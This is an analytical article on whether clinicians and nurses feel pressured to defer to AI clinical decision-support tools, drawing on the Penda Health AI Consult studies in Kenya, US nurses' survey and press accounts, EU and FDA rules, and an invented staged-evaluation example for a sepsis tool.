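Clinic software can record how staff respond to an AI tool during ordinary work, so researchers need not rely only on what staff are willing to say in a questionnaire. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, collected unusually detailed records of such responses in early 2025. It gave half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks their notes and decisions for mistakes, and its managers then pushed these clinicians to act on the most serious warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians and 15 clinics, although the two groups it compares add up to 39,579 visits. OpenAI, which makes the language model behind the tool, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

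### How the tool interrupts

Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one. They type the patient's complaint, the examination, any tests, the diagnosis and the medicines into an electronic record. Each time they finish a part and move on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an older language model, with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

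Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore. Red means a serious safety concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

In one case, a clinician prescribed an antibiotic, metronidazole, for a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although the stool test had found no parasites. The tool gave a red warning that metronidazole was unnecessary, and the clinician removed the drug.

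The timing of the warnings mattered. Penda had first considered checking the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. An earlier warning removes that reason for keeping the original plan, so clinicians might defer to the same tool more early in a consultation than late in it.

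### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software generated and stored the same warnings but did not display them. This amounts to a silent trial, in which a tool runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its output. Clinicians had a month to get used to the tool before the main comparison, which ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

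To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They knew nothing about the tool or the study. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period | Errors avoided per 100 visits, main period |
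|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% | 8.8 |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 7.2 |

These figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 56.6 to 49.4 per 100 visits in the main period. All four reductions in that period were statistically significant, though the one for tests was only just significant. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

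The physicians also saw only the notes. A clinician who examined a child carefully but wrote little would score badly, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

Penda called patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant.

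### Warnings left in red

Penda's managers mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the tool's final check of at least one part of the record was still red.

| | AI group, start | AI group, end | Comparison group, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check of some part was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% |
| Final check of some part was red | 35–40% | 20% | about 40% |

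The comparison group, in which clinicians did not see the warnings, makes this log much more useful than a simple count of overrides. Some red warnings disappear even when nobody sees them, for example because the clinician later fills in a missing detail. Without the comparison group, researchers would have counted all of these disappearances as clinicians following the AI.

These estimates use the midpoints of the ranges in the table and assume that every visit that ended in red also began with a red warning. At first, about 83% of visits that began with a red warning stayed red in the AI group, compared with 84% in the comparison group, so displaying the warnings had hardly changed what clinicians did. By the end, the AI group's figure had fallen to 57%. About half of the fall in the left-in-red rate came from clinicians resolving more warnings, and the rest came from their triggering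 fewer.

Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in first warnings as learning. A clinician who has seen several warnings about metronidazole may stop prescribing it for simple diarrhoea, so no warning appears. But clinicians could also learn what to write in their notes to avoid warnings. Over the study, average note length grew from about 500 to 600 characters in the AI group and from about 400 to 490 in the comparison group, so the tool cannot explain all of the increase unless habits spread between colleagues.

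### How managers got clinicians to respond

Penda's managers reviewed the red warnings after the first month. They found the warnings generally good and worried that clinicians so often left them unresolved. They appointed a high-performing colleague at each clinic as a "peer champion" to coach the others. In teaching sessions, they discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red warning and improved the patient's care. They also recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

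Managers could see the warnings and the final notes, and they tracked how each clinician responded. They sent each clinician in the AI group their own left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their colleagues they ranked in. Many clinicians were surprised by their rank.

Korom and colleagues describe the rankings as positive encouragement, but someone in the bottom tenth might not experience them that way. In Penda's rollout, pressure could have come from managers, from the logging of overrides and from colleagues' use of the tool.

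The score also counted very different behaviour the same way. As the researchers point out, a visit could stay in red because the clinician had not seen the warning, had not read it, or had read it and chosen not to act. Only the last is a considered override, but all three raised the clinician's rate. One clinician complained that "the AI rates me red" for prescribing injections, even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. That is a good reason to give an injection, but keeping to the decision would have worsened the clinician's score.

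Red warnings were informative, but the outside physicians found no meaningful error in many of the visits left in red. They found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the diagnosis stayed red, compared with 20.5% where it ended green. Where treatment stayed red, they found no error in about a third of visits. The error rate for tests was around 30% whatever the colour.

By the end of the study, about a tenth of the AI group left no visits in red. At the start, the clinician at the same point in the ranking had left 20% in red. Because the tool is sometimes wrong, clinicians who never leave a visit in red are a good group in which to look for deference against their own judgement, though some may have become good at avoiding warnings. Among the least compliant clinicians, the share of visits left in red rose again towards the end. The researchers suspect that they had disengaged, but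 some may have decided to trust their own judgement.

Managers had strong reasons to act. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably. Funer and Wiesing's distinction matters here because making clinicians feel obliged to read such a warning protects patients, but feeling obliged to obey it does so only when the warning is right.

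The larger error reductions after February also do not clearly show that the management campaign worked. Penda had made the tool faster and more reliable during the first month, and clinicians had gained practice with it. No group received the improved tool without the coaching and rankings.

### What clinicians said

At the end of the rollout, 36 of the 57 clinicians in the AI group answered an anonymous survey. All of them said AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. Forty-two percent were very satisfied with it and 58% were somewhat satisfied. One wrote that it acts "like a consultant in the room", and another wrote that it can also mislead.

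Penda asked clinicians about quality, satisfaction and whether they would recommend the tool, and invited comments. A clinician could answer all these questions enthusiastically and still feel unable to leave a warning in red. The 21 who did not reply may also have felt differently from those who did. Because the survey was anonymous, researchers cannot compare a clinician's answers with that clinician's left-in-red rate.

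### Telling learning from pressure

The log does not record why the clinician treating the child with diarrhoea removed the metronidazole. The clinician may have found the warning convincing, followed it without thinking, or wanted to avoid leaving another visit marked red.

A fuller account of a case can show why a clinician followed the advice. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer, Njeri, who received a yellow alert about an infant, listened to the heart and heard a sound that suggested a defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri followed the advice because her own examination supported it.

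Penda could have collected similar evidence on a larger scale with two additions to the trial. An outside team could have contacted clinicians soon after a sample of changed decisions and asked them privately which option they now believed was best for the patient. Penda could also have hidden the warnings again for a random half of the AI group and told those clinicians that nobody would score those visits. The software could already run silently, so hiding the warnings would have needed little new technology.

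| Why the clinician had been complying | Red warnings on first check, once hidden and unscored | Private belief after changing a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from earlier warnings | Stay low | Prefers the new decision |
| Persuaded in each case | Stay about as common as before | Prefers the new decision |
| Felt watched | Rise if the clinician had been avoiding warnings for the sake of the score | Often still prefers the original decision |

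Neither addition would identify clinicians who accepted warnings without checking them, but measuring the time between a pop-up's appearance and the clinician's change in response might. Sending the rankings to a randomly chosen half of the AI group would have shown how much of the compliance came from being ranked.

### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after the rollout study ended, a trial of patients' outcomes began in the same network. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in June 2026. The trial was in effect a follow-up to the rollout study, since the tool was almost identical and some of the same people worked on both. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

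This was a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole clinics, wards or clinicians to use a tool or not. It assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Assigning patients individually would have blurred the comparison, because clinicians could apply what they had learned from the tool to patients in the group without it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect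 a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The notes improved again. The odds that an expert panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds that it judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice in 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions unjustified. Since clinicians ignored the advice in 232 cases, at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it. Presumably the panel thought many of them should have followed it more fully.

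According to these figures, clinicians using good advice too little was a bigger problem than clinicians deferring too much. That is hard to reconcile with strong pressure on everyone to defer. However, a clinician who felt pressured might make a small change to satisfy the tool while keeping most of the original plan.

The trial added no incentives or enforcement, but Penda's usual audits, peer review and performance feedback continued, and many of the clinicians had probably just been through the coaching and rankings. The trial therefore shouldn't be treated as a pressure-free version of the first study. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used the tool a few weeks earlier and kept what they had learned, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

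NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the tool did not undermine clinicians' autonomy. Clinicians were allowed to reject its advice and often did, but the trial paper reports no measure of whether they felt obliged to follow it. In discussing autonomy, the paper cites interviews from Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues' *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026), a study of 42 Penda staff in 2024.

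Those staff were using an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and seven interviewees recalled early scepticism or fear that AI would replace them. Feeling obliged to follow the advice was not a theme in the interviews. But clinicians using that version could avoid disagreeing with its advice by not requesting it. The version in the trial checked every visit automatically.

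### Real patients and uncertain answers

In a working clinic, researchers can observe influences that most simulations leave out. Clinicians have other patients waiting, and clinicians in the rollout's AI group spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes in the comparison group. Patients may also want treatment that the tool advises against. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Removing an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription may therefore please a clinician's managers but lead the patient to seek care elsewhere.

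But researchers cannot plant dangerous errors in real consultations, so they can only study the errors the tool makes itself. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the earlier version. The advice was potentially harmful in 115 of them. Clinicians appeared to follow this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, or 58% altogether, but acted on only 22% of beneficial advice.

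Much of this apparent deference to bad advice may be coincidence. The researchers re-examined the cases rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already entered. A clinician who then kept the original plan had not deferred to the AI. The 22%, by contrast, appears to come from visits in which the clinician's own plan carried a risk and needed changing, which takes more effort than leaving it alone.

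Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Penda's own audit of 100 cases with the same version found no unsafe advice, but at the later rate of 7.8%, it would have found about eight cases. The gap is more likely due to differences in the reviewers' standards than to chance.

Correct-switch and correct-hold rates require a reliable right answer, and researchers can get closer to one by examining the patient again. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a language model that advised health workers at two Nigerian clinics. Such checks can help show whether a change of plan was correct, but not whether the health worker agreed with it.

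## Nurses' accounts after AI tools were introduced

The Kenyan studies compared clinicians who saw the AI's warnings with colleagues who did not. US hospitals have widely adopted sepsis alerts and patient risk scores, but the evidence on whether nurses there feel pressured to follow them comes mainly from what nurses have told journalists, survey firms and their union. The accounts help explain why disagreeing with a tool can have bad consequences, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

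Nurses also object to software that plans their shifts or tracks their movements. Complaints about scheduling are weak evidence of pressure to follow clinical tools, because a nurse who cannot change her shifts can still treat a patient as she thinks best. Complaints about tracking are more relevant, because tracking can make it risky for a nurse to override a clinical tool.

### Two sepsis alerts

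Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm had ignored his leukaemia, but she drew his blood anyway, which could expose him to infection and add to his costs. She understood that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved departing from it, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was mistaken. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts. Her account appears in *Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a June 2023 article in *The Wall Street Journal*.

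The test was negative, which doesn't prove the protocol was bad, because any protocol that catches sepsis early will also test many patients who don't have it. But if Beebe still believed when she drew the blood that the patient was better off without the test, she deferred to the protocol against her own judgement.

UC Davis told the newspaper that its protocols were recommended, not required, and that nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse with strong doubts should use her judgement and contact the physician. The hospital and Beebe may have been describing the same rule. A manager sees contacting the physician as a safeguard, but a nurse may experience it as asking permission, and she has to guess what the hospital will later consider blatant. Even if Beebe misunderstood the policy, she felt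 pressure that a researcher who read only the policy would have missed.

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Nevada nurse Adam Hart describes refusing to give intravenous fluids to a patient whose record showed a sepsis flag. He was helping out in his hospital's emergency department, and the patient was an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to start the fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, so it might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the flag and repeated the instruction. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

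A log of treatments would show Hart's case as a successful override and omit the argument. In both cases, the instruction to treat came from a protocol, not from the alert itself, and in Hart's case a colleague enforced the protocol. Hospitals had sepsis protocols before they had AI, so some of this pressure might have existed with a paper checklist.

### Who may override

National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US union of registered nurses, tried to count such conflicts in a survey of 1,042 nurses. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about patient care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. The union asked these nurses whether they could override the algorithm. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

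| Answer | Share of nurses with a conflict | Approximate number | Share of all 1,042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could override | 17% | 43 | 4% |
| Needed a doctor's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 85 | 8% |
| Not allowed to override | 31% | 78 | 7% |
| Remainder | 18% | 45 | 4% |

Nearly two-thirds of the nurses who reported a conflict with the algorithm could not override it on their own authority, but those who could not override it were only about 16% of everyone surveyed. The figures combine decisions about patients with decisions about staffing. They do not show how many nurses went along with the algorithm, or whether the conflict arose once or on every shift.

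Nurses' reports of needing permission are also hard to interpret. Nurses need a doctor's order for many treatments whether or not a hospital uses AI, so some of the 34% may have been describing the ordinary division of authority. An alert can still make it harder for a nurse to act on her own judgment, because she can follow the protocol without calling anyone but must interrupt a doctor and defend her view if she disagrees.

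National Nurses United's 2024 survey drew more than 2,300 responses. Where hospitals used a score to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not modify it to reflect their own judgement. Where devices used images and sound to assess conditions such as pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the software's assessment. These questions were about editing the output, which is different from acting against it. A hospital might reasonably stop staff from altering a calculated score. A nurse who thinks the score is too low can still write down her concerns and call a doctor, so she is under pressure only if people treat the score as final.

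### What it costs to disagree

In comments to a White House office, National Nurses United (2023) described two ways the software can make disagreement difficult. A "hard stop" keeps the clinician on the screen until they take the required action or enter an approved response. A "soft stop" lets them continue but displays a notice that they are departing from the recommendation, and sometimes that the system will report this to management.

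A measure of pressure should treat hard stops and soft stops differently. A clinician facing a hard stop with no acceptable way out cannot override the tool, however confident they are, and the remedy is to change the software. A soft stop leaves the choice open but attaches a consequence to it. Soft stops are therefore better for studying perceived pressure, and researchers could easily vary whether the notice mentions management.

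The most recent figures on these burdens come from an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by the research firm Black Book. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI. Fifty-seven percent had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.

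Written explanations for rejecting alerts can protect a nurse if someone later questions her decision, and a hospital can read them to find out where its tool goes wrong. But the more false alarms the tool gives, the more time nurses spend writing them. Suppose a nurse gets ten alerts in a shift and each rejection takes four minutes to explain. If five alerts are wrong, rejecting them takes her 20 minutes, compared with four minutes if only one is wrong. Partridge and colleagues argued that an accurate tool could create a duty to follow it, whereas the pressure from paperwork is greatest when the tool is often wrong.

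In the Black Book survey, 71% of nurses said the systems could trace activities to an individual nurse, 51% said managers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. A manager looking at a dashboard may see that a nurse like Hart did not give fluids after an alert, but not that her reason was the patient's dialysis catheter. In its 2023 comments, the union alleged that employers coach or discipline nurses who do not conform, but it gave no figures for how often this happens.

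Even a formal right to override an AI tool can add to a nurse's worries. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Castillo, the union's executive director, told US senators that AI companies and health care employers use the right to override as a reason to hold clinicians liable for harm. Castillo still wanted the law to guarantee that right, but considered it insufficient alone. This is close to the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues described.

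If the 202 nurses were a random sample of US nurses, the 38% figure would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true share could be between about 31% and 45%. Some of the other 62% may have been undecided rather than feeling unsafe. The nurses were also describing several kinds of AI at once. About two-thirds of them used predictive risk alerts, but 59% used staffing algorithms and about half used software that drafts notes.

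Some nurses responded to tracking in ways that did not involve following clinical advice. Just over half had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave care, to avoid negative flags. A hospital could therefore see better scores without knowing whether care had improved. The Kenyan clinics had the same problem, because clinicians there might have learned to write notes that avoided red warnings. A third of the nurses were also less willing to report a near miss, so hospitals cannot rely on incident reports to reveal the problem.

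### Alerts that staff ignore

At Yale's hospitals, a sepsis model from the records company Epic issued more than 140,000 alerts in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged only 13% of them. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports the figure, and AgileMD sells a competing tool, eCART, so it had an interest in the comparison. Even so, roughly 120,000 unacknowledged alerts are hard to reconcile with nurses generally feeling strong pressure to follow AI alerts.

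As with the red warnings in Kenya, a nurse can leave an alert unacknowledged without having decided to override it. The nurse may already be treating the patient for sepsis, or may have stopped reading alerts because so many were wrong. American Nurse describes a nurse, Maria, who had three false alarms in a month and began to delay her response to each new alert while she worked out whether it was real. Half of the nurses in the Black Book survey used workarounds to reduce alerts.

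Staff at Yale responded very differently to eCART. Nurses completed a sepsis screen, an assessment of how worried they were, or both for more than 90% of patients whose eCART score rose. Yale tracks whether staff acknowledge these warnings promptly and complete the follow-up steps. Tracking may have raised the response rate, but eCART may also give better warnings, and its steps may fit more easily into a nurse's work. Nobody randomly assigned staff to tracking, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Filling in a screening form also differs from deferring to a treatment recommendation, particularly if the form asks for the nurse's own view.

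A hospital can have both ignored alerts and nurses who feel unsafe overriding the tool. A nurse may be able to leave an alert unanswered without explaining why or being noticed, but refusing a blood test or a litre of fluid that a protocol requires after the alert means disagreeing with someone, often in writing. Researchers should therefore record what the hospital requires after each alert, because an average across all alerts could hide strong pressure in the few cases where nurses must respond.

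Some policies require nurses to consider a tool's advice but not to follow it, a distinction Funer and Wiesing make. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, for example, bedside staff had to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimated that about half the alerts were false and told Scientific American that the requirement took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

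Hospitals have also dropped or adapted tools. UC Davis tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs, for about a year and then chose not to adopt it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. At Brigham & Women's Hospital in Boston, nurses were hesitant about Concern, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write. Hospital leaders assured them that it was meant to support their judgement, and Patricia Dykes, who directs patient safety research there, said that such tools can increase nurses' autonomy. A nurse may well find it easier to disagree with a score that she knows reflects her colleagues' concerns, but the hospital would need to ask its nurses to find out.

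### The AI Now report and the hospital company's objection

In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a longer account of nurses' experiences. It opens with a night shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse, which combines the experiences of real nurses. She deals with at least eight kinds of AI and spends part of the night looking for errors in AI-written summaries and orders.

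According to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, the researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park examine three tools in depth: a scheduling program, a camera system for monitoring patients and a charting application. Their report therefore covers sepsis alerts less than its subject might suggest. None of the nurses interviewed had used the camera system.

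HCA Healthcare, the hospital company that uses the scheduling program, objected that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure its impact. HCA is right that these comments can't show how common the experiences are, and the researchers acknowledge this. Wells replied that qualitative work matters because independent research on these tools is scarce. Comments from 16 people can still reveal a problem that a questionnaire would have left out, as the Shared CAIRE interviews did with doctors.

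The two sides also disagreed about overrides. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could change the schedules, while HCA said that its nurse leaders could change or override them when patients' needs required it. As at UC Davis, the nurse's account of what seemed possible on the ward differed from the company's account of what the rules allowed. A researcher could check whether schedules could be changed in practice by asking nurse leaders how often they had tried and what happened.

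### Who answers, and compared with what

Nurses who have had a bad experience with AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, which could greatly change the results. Suppose only 5% of nurses had been prompted against their judgement, but those nurses were six times as likely as others to respond. They would make up 24% of respondents, the same share as in the union's first survey. Nobody knows the real difference in response rates, so the true figure could be close to 24% or far below it.

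The union's position may also have influenced who responded. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour critics of workplace AI, though not opposed to all of it. Two years before Beebe's story appeared, National Nurses United (2021) told a government agency that employers often required rigid adherence to clinical algorithms.

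The press accounts are less independent than they look. The 2023 story about sepsis, Scientific American's article and Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* all quote the same nurse, Beebe, so they do not amount to three cases. Beebe is a union representative, and Jeff Breslin, who told *The Wall Street Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, is a vice-president of the union, though their experience is still evidence.

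Incredible Health, a company that recruits nurses for hospitals, surveyed 2,240 US nurses for its *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026). Among those who used AI, 86% were satisfied with it, whereas 48% of the Black Book nurses were dissatisfied with how their hospitals had introduced it. The two results are compatible, because Incredible Health's nurses used AI mostly for administrative work, and a nurse who likes having help with notes may still resent a compulsory sepsis protocol. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether nurses feel free to disagree with AI.

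Even a perfectly representative survey would not show how much of the pressure came from AI, because these surveys have no measurements from before the tools arrived and no comparison group working without them. The union's 2021 comments describe a similar pressure that can arise without an AI recommendation. If a hospital judges doctors by their patients' average stay in intensive care, a doctor may feel pushed to move a patient out early. Nurses who followed protocols and reported to managers before AI might have given many of the same answers then.

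Late surveys can also miss pressure that has turned into reliance. Clinicians warned *The Wall Street Journal* that nurses penalised for overriding an algorithm would come to rely on it more. A nurse who no longer forms a separate opinion could truthfully report that she felt free to disagree. Hospitals that have not yet introduced an alert can ask their nurses how free they feel to depart from the existing sepsis protocol. They can repeat the question once the alert is running, preferably while some wards are still without it.

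## What each design can show, and a staged study that combines them

Each way of studying the pressure to follow AI advice leaves something out.

| Design | Separates persuasion, inattention and obligation? | Stakes | Gives a rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors on a screen | Seldom, because few studies ask what doctors privately believe | Low | Yes, for following wrong advice |
| Intensive care simulation with a nurse | Partly, because the nurse adds pressure and cameras record what doctors look at | Low, with some social pressure | Yes, but a very imprecise one |
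| Simulated consultations with interviews | Partly, from doctors' own accounts | Low, with some social pressure | No |
| Mock juries, patients and colleagues | No, they measure a possible cause of obligation | None for the people judging | Yes, for blame |
| Questionnaires | Can separate obligation from persuasion, but cannot detect inattention | Depends on the decision in question | Yes, for reported pressure |
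| Live trial with a comparison group | No | Real | Yes, for changed decisions |
| Nurses' reports after rollout | Sometimes, in individual accounts | Real | Not a reliable one |

The studies of real care reveal little about why people comply, and participants have little at stake in the experiments that could explain it. None of the designs has precisely measured how often people defer against their own judgement. But the designs can fill some of each other's gaps. Interviews provide wording for a questionnaire, and mock juries show which consequences a simulation should imitate. Researchers can run the designs in sequence, starting with those that put no patient at risk.

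### How staged evaluation works

In a staged evaluation, a tool reaches more patients only after it has done well in earlier tests. A clinical AI tool could go through four stages:

- a silent trial, with the tool's output hidden from the people giving care
- a simulation, in which clinicians use the tool on invented or past cases
- a small live pilot, in which a few clinicians use it on real patients
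- a randomised expansion, in which chance decides which wards get the tool first

The best-known guidance on the live pilot is DECIDE-AI, a checklist that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed with 151 experts from 18 countries and published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). They compare early AI studies to the first two phases of drug testing, which check a drug's safety before a large trial tests whether it works. They call an evaluation "live" if the decisions affect patients' care and "shadow mode" if they don't. A silent trial is therefore a shadow-mode evaluation, which DECIDE-AI does not cover.

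The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Its human-factors items cover how people work with the tool, including how usable it is and how their performance changes with practice. Some of the experts wanted researchers to finish human-factors testing before the tool reached a ward. The group that settled the final wording agreed that early testing is useful but thought it could not reveal every problem that arises in live care. Early testing can also miss some of the pressure clinicians feel, because no real manager reads the override log in a simulation.

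Vasey and colleagues count both clinicians and patients as study participants, because researchers also collect data about the clinicians, such as why they departed from a recommendation. A study of pressure also needs to ask clinicians why they followed recommendations, because those who deferred to the tool have no override to explain.

The DECIDE-AI experts considered an item on users' trust but left it out because there was no commonly accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. Perceived pressure has no validated scale either. A hospital could therefore report a pilot exactly as DECIDE-AI recommends without learning whether clinicians felt free to disagree with the tool. DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following it does not prove a study was well designed.

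DECIDE-AI treats a comparison group as optional, because a pilot is usually too small to show whether a tool improves care. A comparison group matters more in a study of pressure, because without one researchers could blame the tool for pressure that was already there.

### What regulators ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor current US guidance on decision-support software requires anyone to measure pressure to defer to AI. The EU law comes closer, because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended up to 27 July 2026).

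A provider might meet these rules with an override button and a warning about automation bias, even if nurses expected to be disciplined for pressing the button. Arguably, such a nurse isn't really able to override the system, but the article doesn't specify how to test this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective human oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check.

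According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, and a system already on the market by then will fall under them only if its design later changes significantly. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

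The rules may change again before 2028. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate those in medical device law. The committee also wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices, and health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. These proposals are not yet law.

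*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final but not legally binding guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States. It mainly explains which decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The full text, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

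Software falls outside the definition of a device only if, among other things, it lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to check this. It expects automation bias to increase when there is little time to consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions remains a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers also remains a device, and this could include a preference predictor for relatives.

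Usability testing could show that a doctor understands why the tool recommends a vasopressor, but not whether the doctor felt free to give fluid instead. Both sets of rules also focus on the product, whereas much of the pressure comes from the hospital, which decides who reads the override log and what happens to staff who appear in it. A hospital that wants to know about this pressure will therefore have to study it voluntarily.

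### A worked example for a sepsis tool

The hospital, the tool and the results in this example are invented. The tool recommends either more fluid or a vasopressor for patients with sepsis whose blood pressure stays low after some fluid. Two intensive care wards each make about ten such decisions a day.

**Silent trial.** The tool runs for 20 days, covering 400 decisions, but doctors don't see its recommendations. Its recommendation differs from the doctor's order in 80 decisions, or 20%. Independent specialists review these 80 cases without knowing which option came from the tool. They prefer the tool's option in 40 cases and the doctor's in 25, and have no preference in 15. Doctors who always followed the tool would improve more decisions than they worsened, but they would still worsen 25 of the 400.

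Those patients received the doctor's treatment, so nobody can tell how they would have fared under the tool's advice. The researchers also need to agree beforehand on what to do if the hidden output reveals an immediate danger that staff have missed.

**Simulation.** Doctors from other wards each work through 13 cases. Ten are cases in which the AI and clinicians disagreed during the silent trial, and three contain planted errors. If doctors' first judgements differ from the AI's in about 80% of the cases, each doctor provides roughly ten disagreements. Thirteen randomly chosen cases would provide only two or three.

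For each case, the doctor records a first judgement, sees the AI's advice, and enters an order in a mock patient record. The doctor also answers "Which option do you now believe is best for this patient?" on a separate device that only the researchers can read. Asking this before the order may make doctors reluctant to contradict their answer, and asking it afterwards may lead them to justify their order, so the researchers can ask a random half of the doctors before and the other half after. If the doctor first preferred fluid and the AI recommends a vasopressor, the private answer and the order can combine in four ways.

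| Private belief after advice | Order | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
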